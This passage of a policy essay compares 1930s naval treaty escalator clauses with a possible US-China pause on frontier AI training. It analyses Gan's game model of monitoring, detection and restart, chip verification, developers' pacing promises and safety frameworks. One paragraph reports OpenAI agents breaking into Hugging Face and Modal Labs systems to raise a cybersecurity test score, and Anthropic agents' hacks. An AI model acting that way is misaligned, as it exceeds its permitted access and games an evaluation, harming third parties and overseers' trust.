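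Japan did have reason to fear a larger response. Grew reported in 1936 that its navy minister had warned that publishing Japan's plans could draw it into a ruinously expensive naval competition. But the 1936 treaty already let members build as many battleships as they liked. In February 1938, the US Congress was considering an 800-million-dollar naval bill that did not depend on an escalator clause. The bill would have allowed the president to suspend construction if the powers agreed on new limits. This offered Japan something like the return to the quota in Abreu's scheme, though the United States would have kept building any ships it had already begun.

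Neither the threat nor the offer persuaded Japan to return. It wanted an end to its inferior ratio, and the attachés in Tokyo thought that a few exceptionally powerful ships might make up for its smaller fleet. Secrecy made that strategy more attractive because the treaty members could respond only to what they suspected. In July 1938, the British government told Parliament that it saw nothing to gain from approaching Japan again.

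### Whether the clause prolonged the limits

The clause may still have helped to preserve limits among the remaining members. Under the Washington treaty, one country's notice of termination had ended everyone's obligations. In 1938, the members raised the maximum size of battleships but kept the exchange of information and the limits on guns, carriers and submarines. The US Navy had wanted permission to exceed the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted it only for types that the United States intended to build larger, and the government requested it only for battleships.

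The best evidence that the procedure mattered is that the United States changed its mind. Hull wrote that it had agreed to a new upper limit largely because of the British arguments. Article 25 gave Britain and France three months to make their case. That delay was tolerable because Japan needed about four years to build *Yamato*. A developer can complete a large training run within months, so under a training cap the same delay could use up much of the time other members have to respond.

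The new limit may not have restrained anyone much. The United States based its figure on a study of what its navy needed, although the figure was about 4,000 tons below the first sketches. According to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *SIZE OF BATTLESHIPS* (1938), Hermann Göring's newspaper had written in April that Germany was free to build 42,000-ton battleships if Britain began to. Germany's signature on a common limit therefore looked like a success, but Germany had been building the *Bismarck* since 1936 at more than 41,000 tons while declaring it to be 35,000.

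A treaty without an escalator clause might also have survived, since its members could have agreed to amend it. There was little time to see whether the higher limit would work, because war broke out in Europe fourteen months after the protocol, and the treaty allowed any member at war to suspend its obligations.

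## A US–China pause on frontier training

If the United States and China paused frontier training, either might have only months to discover a secret breach by the other and act on it, whereas the naval powers of the 1930s had years to answer a rival's secret battleship. The two governments have not agreed to such a pause, but they have begun to discuss the risks of AI. Gan's game between two AI powers can help work out what a pause would need.

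### Where the talks stand

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit that month, they formalized the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House expected the next meeting by November, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

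Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposes global AI regulation, while Xi wants cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed on one thing, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

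None of this limits training, but the dialogue could still prepare for a limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to develop verification measures with China.

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a pause in detail. It is built around a recommendation called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

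Gan wrote the November 2026 paper partly to test this plan. A pause works only if each country can respond in time when the other secretly advances, so Gan examines how much time there is and what a country gives up by using it.

### The four payoffs

In Gan's game, a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it advances and the other does not respond in time. A catastrophe destroys everything for both. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

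| Outcome for a country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and its rival does not answer | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: its rival advances and it does not answer | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value, minus the cost. For example, cooperation gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

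Gan chose all these inputs for illustration and states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. If nobody monitors the pause, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would have got 2.5 by pausing. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

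Each country is tempted to breach the pause in secret. If one withdrew openly, its rival would restart training at once, and the withdrawing country's payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.0. In the emissions example, by contrast, a country could gain by leaving openly.

### When a restart is credible

Suppose that one country discovers in time that the other has been advancing. It can restart its own training, which leads to the contested race and a payoff of 1.0, or it can keep waiting and get 0.6. It restarts. In Gan's notation, restarting is worthwhile if

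(1 − *p*₂)*χZ* > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y*.

The left side is the strategic control that the country recovers. *Z* is the value of full control, *χ* is the country's share in a contested race, and *p*₂ is the risk of catastrophe when both countries advance. The right side is what the country loses by recovering that control: the extra cost of advancing instead of pausing (*c* − *d*), plus the added risk to survival, which is valued at *Y*, when two countries advance instead of one. With Gan's inputs, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

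When the other country restarts training, the violator's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. This requires no over-provision, because the other country trains only as much as is in its own interest. The response is similar to Saudi Arabia's decision in 1985 to stop holding back its oil output to make room for other producers. But it also ends the pause, because an agreement between two countries has no other members to maintain it.

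The threat would fail the stricter test of being renegotiation-proof. Both countries would get 2.5 by returning to the pause and only 1.0 by racing, so after a defection was discovered, both would have reason to forgive it and resume the pause. A country that counted on forgiveness would get 2.5 if caught and 3.2 if not, so no monitoring short of certain detection would deter it. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country that has begun to advance cannot stop until the game ends, and lists renegotiation among the model's omissions.

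### How likely detection has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the rival discovers a secret breach and answers it in time. The violator then gets 1.0 with probability *q* and 3.2 otherwise. Complying is at least as good if

2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

Monitoring can therefore deter breaches even if it would miss most of them. Gan measures the intensity of monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings it would produce per month during a breach. If the response window is *w* months, the probability of a finding within it is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, a probability of 32% requires 0.032 findings a month, which means that monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a hidden programme.

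The level of monitoring, *m*, must be high enough to deter defection but low enough that both countries will pay for it. In the game, the leader proposes a level, the follower accepts or refuses it, and each country pays 27*m* before the pause begins. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum needed for deterrence is below this limit, so a pause is possible.

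The monitoring that the two countries would be willing to pay for offers limited protection against breaches that happen for reasons outside the model. At the minimum level of monitoring, such a breach would succeed 68% of the time. Even the most they would pay for would catch only about 49% of breaches within 12 months. To hold the chance of success to 10%, each country would have to pay 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

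Meeting both conditions still does not guarantee a pause. If each country expects the other to advance, each does best by advancing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after they agree on monitoring. Gan shows only that a pause can hold if both expect it to. Finus made a similar point about climate treaties, where having no treaty is always an equilibrium.

### Threatening a harsher race

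A responder might try to deter defection more strongly by threatening to over-provide training. Gan does not consider this threat, so the calculations below are not from Gan's paper, though they use its inputs.

Suppose training faster than in an ordinary restart would raise the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 50%. Each side would then get 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.7 instead of 1.0. Because a violator would have more to lose, the probability of a timely response needed to deter it would fall to (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 0.7), or 28%. The table extends the calculation to worse races.

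| Risk of catastrophe in the race | Payoff to each side | Probability of a timely response that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (ordinary restart) | 1.0 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 28% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 25% |
| 100% | −0.8 | 17.5% |

Once the responder has discovered the breach, it can get 1.0 from an ordinary restart or 0.7 from carrying out the threat to over-provide, so it prefers the ordinary restart. A rival can work this out beforehand. The threat is therefore not credible unless something commits the responder to it, and the farsighted rule has the same weakness. If the risk in the race rose above about 53%, the responder would even prefer to keep waiting.

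The responder also gives up more, relative to the violator's loss, than each punishing country did in the emissions treaty. There, each of the six countries gave up 0.176 to help take 0.904 from the leaver. Here, the responder loses 0.3 to take 0.3 from the violator, because a catastrophe would hit both equally. The threat also achieves little even if the violator believes it. To deter a violation, even a threat of certain catastrophe would have to be combined with a 17.5% chance of a timely response.

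The calculation changes if training faster would win the responder a larger share of control. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, a responder that expected more than 65% of control, instead of half, would get a payoff above 1.0. It would then choose the faster race for its own gain, so the threat would be credible but would no longer be over-provision. But the violator could also speed up, which would leave the shares unchanged and raise the risk.

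### Why the response window shrinks

The response window depends on how quickly a country that advances in secret can overtake a rival that has stopped. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag, because it learns less from the paused leader as the gap closes. The window for a secret advance by the leader is also 12 months, but Gan assumes that figure instead of deriving it.

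During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same while both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so a country can do research twice as fast after a year. A secret programme that starts later therefore makes the same gain in capability in less time. Deterrence still requires a 32% chance of a timely response, but the monitors have less time to achieve it, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive.

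| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperation, minus monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months and cooperation becomes worth less to them than the 1.0 they would get by racing. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but neither country would pay for it.

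Gan's calculation treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. Gan acknowledges that in the main example, even if the leader paused for the full three years while the follower advanced, it would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A follower's breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation. If all that matters is who reaches that level of AI first, the follower has much less to gain from a breach than Gan assumes.

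### What moves the date

The table shows how long cooperation lasts under other assumptions. The dates are Gan's, except the one for a harsher race, which is an estimate from Gan's figures.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A restart takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
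| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Both countries believe a threat of a race with a 50% risk | About 23 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is six months behind | Cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
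| The leader expects 60% of control in a contested race | 2.9 |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. Delay in restarting is nearly as serious, because every month spent organising the response shortens the window. Under the 1936 naval treaty, members had to wait three months before exceeding its limits. A wait that long would bring Gan's date forward to about month 7.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more attractive. Under this term, the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulations of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breach slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, so cooperation can hold with a window of 5.44 months instead of 6.89.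 The term lengthens the pause by more than the threat of a harsher race would, and neither country has to promise anything it would later prefer not to do. Inspectors would also have to verify the research, but the term is worth having unless that raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

The follower catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. In the main example, the follower learns mostly from the leader's advances, so it has less to learn as it closes the gap. A follower with as much computing power as the leader does its own research, which does not slow down in the same way, and it catches up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow a pause between such rivals to begin, and by Gan's formula it would last about five months.

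When the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. Nobody knows how long a lead it would need to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment at Forethought, a research organisation, a reader raises the same doubt about how fast a defector could gain one.

Plan A proposes a 60-month pause, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in the main example. Gan describes the model's dates as boundaries for chosen inputs, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, but the gap remains large even if AI progresses more slowly. In a version of the model where AI takes twice as long to advance at full speed and the proposed pause is 72 months, cooperation holds only until month 19.1.

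The growth of computing power matters more, and Plan A encourages it. The plan restrains progress mainly by limiting improvements in algorithms, while the stock of chips keeps growing. *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions, cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra chips are "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to frontier research if the agreement broke down. The list suggests working out a version of the plan that would limit computing power instead. In Gan's model, the response window would not shrink at all under such a pause, because a secret programme that started late would have no more computing power than one that started early.

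The AI Futures Project answers that algorithms leak to hidden projects but chips do not. A hidden project therefore falls further behind if legal computing power grows while algorithms stand still. This is also a fair reply to Gan's calculation, which assumes that the secret programme's computing power doubles every six months along with everyone else's. If inspectors could keep new chips out of hidden sites, a secret programme would gain little by waiting, and the window would shrink more slowly or not at all. The growing stock of legal chips would then be dangerous mainly after an open withdrawal or a seizure of the declared data centres, when the rival would at least know it had to respond.

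### If the race is more dangerous

The 40% risk in the contested race is half the 80% chance of catastrophe in a scenario Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, where two countries race at full speed. The 80% figure is based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a single developer at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

With a risk of 80%, a contested race would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that kept waiting could not do worse, because even if catastrophe were certain, it would lose only the 0.2 it gives up by pausing. It would therefore wait, and because the other country would know this, monitoring could not deter a breach. Even an ordinary restart would then be over-provision of training, since the responder would be training more than it wanted to.

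Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, so the threat to restart training becomes credible after 6.1 months. Before then, the pause would have to rely on something other than that threat. Afterward, monitoring can deter a breach, and cooperation holds until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short.

A much safer race is no better for the agreement. If a single developer at full speed carries a risk of 25%, a race between two carries 28%, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries then gain so little from cooperating that they will pay very little for monitoring, and cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3. A pause that depends on the threat of restarting therefore needs a race dangerous enough that the countries will pay to avoid it, but still safe enough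 that the threat is credible.

These risks also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the final level of capability ends the danger from the other. With that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower instead continues to the final level with its weaker safety research, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

### What inspectors could detect

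Gan does not estimate how many findings real inspectors would make or what they would cost. The evidence is better for declared data centres than for hidden ones.

Inspectors could start with simple methods at declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that they could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judges that inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training rather than running finished models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's staff could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

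Plan A would move nearly all chips to licensed data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would send auditors to the other's centres, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready. American and Chinese researchers have begun to compare verification methods. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the methods by whether they rely on oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure, and caution that they differ in maturity and need more testing.

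Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips from their power use and from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Readers who discussed the estimate equated the middle of that range to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Satellites reliably find data centres of 10 megawatts or more. To keep every site below that size, a government would have to spread 1.5 million H100s over about 150 locations, or fewer if it used more efficient chips.

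Past smuggling suggests that diversion on some scale is realistic. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) reports an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The smugglers were evading American export controls and did not face the inspections that a treaty would bring.

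A small number of chips is enough to exceed the cap but probably not to overtake the frontier. At a third of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in less than four days. The 1.5 million would need about half an hour. Overtaking the frontier takes far longer, because the hidden project must also do the research. Gan's follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, which is roughly the scale of the largest hidden project that the AI Futures Project considers likely. Even with the leader's algorithms to copy, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

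The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a hidden project stays undetected and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%. With Gan's payoffs, a 10% chance of a breakout and a 90% chance of a contested race give an expected payoff of 1.22, far below the 2.5 from complying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter objects that China would gain from cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. Gan's figures partly support this, since 1.22 is more than the 1.0 China would get with no agreement. But deterrence depends on whether cheating is better than complying, so the objection holds only if China values American delay so highly that it hardly cares about the risk of catastrophe or the harm from a race.

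### How sure the responder must be

In Gan's game every finding is true, and both countries know it. Real evidence would more often resemble the reports about Japan's battleships, which Hull did not find completely convincing. It is especially hard to show that something does not exist, so a country that complies may be unable to clear itself of suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges.

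Gan's payoffs can also be used to calculate how sure a country should be of a breach before it restarts training, although Gan does not do this. Suppose that the country must decide at once, and that a restart always leads to a contested race. Restarting is worth 1.0 to it, while waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is really advancing and 2.5 if the suspicion is false. It should restart only if it is at least 79% sure of the breach. Monitoring that produces many vague suspicions and few firm findings would therefore deter less than one would expect from its number of alerts.

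Over-provision would make this worse. A responder committed to the harsher race, worth 0.7, would need to be about 95% sure of a violation before it preferred acting to waiting. The severity of the punishment would give it more reason to doubt ambiguous evidence, and a careful violator could exploit that doubt.

More intrusive inspections would give firmer evidence but also reveal more about each country's laboratories and military projects. Gan's model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, not this security risk. If the risk is large, the two countries would agree to less monitoring than the model allows.

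Another difficulty is that Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A assumes the United States can command industry as China does and that China is as open to audit as the United States. In Friedman's view, verification does not solve each government's problem of controlling those who act for it. This objection is weaker against the restart than against the pause. To restart, the American government would mostly have to stop holding its companies back, but to keep the pause, it would have to restrain several firms that each have their own reasons to train.

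## Promises by competing AI developers

To maintain a pause, the American government would have to restrain several competing companies. In 2026 the heads of these companies began to say publicly that they wanted to slow down, mostly on condition that the others did too. If the companies agreed on a training cap among themselves, any of them could punish a breach by training more. The company doing so would profit from the extra training, so the threat would be credible to rivals, but a developer could also abuse it.

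### What the developers promised in September 2026

The promises followed a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then paused some of its training after incidents with its own agents, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

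On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Its commitment to the second was conditional on participation by the whole industry and some help from government, and its commitment to the third on participation by other states. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

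Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. None of the four named a limit on training or promised a specific response if another developer defected.

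In June, Anthropic said it would not stop alone because a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers to stop together, under rules on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. Fortune (2026) adds that these developers would have to come from more than one country. OpenAI argued instead that month that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

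These conditions work like the threat in the four-party example, where each party holds back only if the others do. But the developers have so far applied them to joining an agreement, and there is no cap yet for anyone to breach.

### What has followed

On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed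 The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala), but Open Magazine reports that the government was considering giving it legal force.

Anthropic went further on its own at the end of November. It promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

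| Measure | Who has promised it | Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with an employee's access | Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Anthropic's evaluators have started work |
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | None | Voluntary |
| A wait before using new models in AI research | Anthropic | None | 14 days, as an experiment |
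| Delay of the next model | Anthropic | None | At least six weeks |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Nobody yet | Agreement among developers, with government support | No agreement |
| A pause | Nobody yet | Several developers in several countries stop together | Amodei opposes it |

Only the measures that needed no agreement have taken effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legislation that would apply a speed limit to every frontier developer, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. This weakens Anthropic's June offer of a conditional pause, because a rival that met the conditions might now wonder whether Anthropic would still want one.

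Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities of most concern. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, if the waits did not overlap with other work.

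The delays seem to have done Anthropic little harm. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced them. The rise may have had other causes, such as the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. A two-week wait is also easier for a company to keep to than a cap that lasts for years.

Even a longer wait might not make the world safer if only some developers observed it. Gan simulates a leading country that makes its developers wait before using new models for research, while a foreign follower keeps racing. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own development but raises the risk for the world. It delays the leader mostly late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Minimum requirements on computing power spread the delay more evenly and avoid much of this problem. The figures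 are illustrative, but they suggest that even the waiting period Amodei proposes for legislation could backfire if it bound American developers while a foreign rival kept racing.

### What the safety frameworks allow

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which state the tests and safeguards they require before they train, use or release a dangerous model. Some also address the case where a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards. The companies revise these frameworks often, so each entry in the table applies to the version with the date shown.

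| Framework | What the developer may do if a rival proceeds without equivalent safeguards | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Lower its own safeguards for the same kind of danger | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 | Continue development, unless it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | It undertakes to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts |
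| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Leave out safeguards that the rest of the field does not adopt | No fixed minimum for this case |

All three versions allow the developer to do less than it would otherwise require of itself, and none promises more restraint or safety work in response to a rival doing less. OpenAI keeps the firmest lower limit, since it must remain safer than the company it is responding to, but that limit depends on the rival's safeguards. If those are very weak, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still meet this condition, although the condition on overall risk might stop it sooner.

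Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A later version let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but required it to then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 version dropped the general commitment to pause. Coinlive reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a promise to halt training on its own was meaningless if competitors kept going.

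These clauses resemble the self-interested response in Masoudi's emissions treaty more than the farsighted rule. A developer relaxes its limits because its own restraint now achieves less, and the harm to the rival is incidental. OpenAI's version forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, which rules out a punishment that would work by making the world more dangerous. A rival may still lose sales when OpenAI responds, but the framework does not require OpenAI to take those sales away.

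Anthropic has promised to delay while it is ahead. If a rival catches up, Anthropic is released from the promise and both companies train. This deters a rival from catching up only if the rival values Anthropic's restraint more than its own progress. A company that wants to lead the market has no such preference, particularly if it expects to catch up anyway.

### Why more competitors make a race more dangerous

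Gan's game has two countries, but a cap among developers has to keep more parties in the agreement. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish wins, but its AI causes a disaster if its precautions prove inadequate. Adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, because each team has more rivals to beat and so more reason to skip precautions. Greater hostility between the teams has the same effect, because each team minds more if another wins.

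In that model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind takes more risks to catch up, and the leader may then respond. Members of a cap need to know whether their rivals comply, but they may be safer not knowing exactly how advanced those rivals are. The embedded evaluators could tell the other members whether a developer has stayed below the cap while keeping its test results confidential.

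In Gan's more recent model, which adds timing, an American developer that trailed another by six months but had as much computing power would catch up 4.4 months after the leader stopped. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that time. A leading developer can therefore pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, but not for a long time. Among developers with no clear leader, even a short delay could change who is ahead.

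### A profitable punishment is also a pretext

An oil exporter that floods the market to punish a breach usually loses revenue, whereas an AI developer that exceeds a training cap to punish one gets a better model to sell. Other developers can therefore believe its threat to retaliate, which solves the farsighted rule's credibility problem. But the developer also has a reason to exceed the cap when nobody has cheated, and it could use an accusation of cheating to justify doing so.

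The temptation can be put in numbers. Suppose a developer gains *g* by exceeding the cap. If the alleged breach is real, the agreement has already failed, and the developer loses nothing more by responding. If the allegation is false, the developer has ended a working agreement and loses *v*. Let *p* be the probability, in its own judgment, that the breach is real. Declaring a breach is then worth

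*g* − (1 − *p*)*v*,

while doing nothing is worth 0. The developer declares a breach when

*p* > 1 − *g*/*v*.

With *v* = 3 and *g* = 1, it needs to be more than two thirds sure before making an accusation. If *g* = 2, one third is enough, so it would make an accusation it thought was probably false. Once *g* exceeds *v*, it needs no evidence at all.

Suppose a rival breaches the cap in 10% of inspection periods, and monitoring produces a warning in 60% of the periods with a breach and 10% of those without one. In 100 periods there would be 6 true warnings and 9 false ones, so a warning raises the probability of a breach from 10% to only 40%. A developer with *g* = 1 would wait for better evidence, while one with *g* = 2 would declare a breach and be wrong three times out of five.

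When developers rely on separate information, a false accusation becomes more likely as their number grows. Suppose that five developers all comply and that each has an independent 10% chance of receiving a false warning in a given period. The chance that at least one receives a false warning is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they all rely on the same information, it stays at 10%. An agreement that any member can end on its own evidence is therefore more likely to end because of a false warning when members do not share what they know, and competitors normally do not.

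A hasty accusation does not prove bad faith. The simple formula leaves out the harm a developer suffers by ignoring a real breach. If that harm is *h*, the threshold becomes (*v* − *g*)/(*v* + *h*). With *v* = 3 and both *g* and *h* equal to 1, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. So a developer that fears being overtaken may act on the same weak evidence as one that wants an excuse, and outsiders will have trouble telling them apart. Even a call for restraint raises suspicion in this industry. When Amodei published the September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

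### Making false accusations less attractive

An agreement could let someone who gains nothing from finding a breach decide whether one has occurred. Suppose that in the example an independent panel acts only when two separate sources warn of a breach. If the sources' errors were independent, both would give a warning in 36% of periods with a breach but in only 1% of periods without one. A breach would then be 80% likely after two warnings, above the threshold of two thirds. The panel would miss more breaches than a single source would, but 36% is still slightly more than the 32% chance of a timely response that deters a secret breach with Gan's payoffs.

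The embedded evaluators are the obvious source of such findings. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned Huamani and Chan that such audits remain under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish what they are committing to. A developer that can dismiss its evaluators can prevent a finding against itself. Evaluators inside the declared laboratories would also not see a training run in an undeclared data centre.

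A proportionate response may be an equally simple remedy. The London naval treaty of 1930 gave members a similar right when another member used its escalator clause. The effect on false accusations depends on how much a smaller response reduces the gain from exceeding the cap relative to the harm from a mistake. If it halves both, the ratio *g*/*v* and the temptation stay the same, although a mistake does less harm. To raise the threshold, the rule has to reduce the gain more than the harm.

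| Situation | *g* | *v* | Certainty needed | Does a developer act on 40% evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from extra training | 1 | 3 | 67% | No |
| Large gain | 2 | 3 | 33% | Yes |
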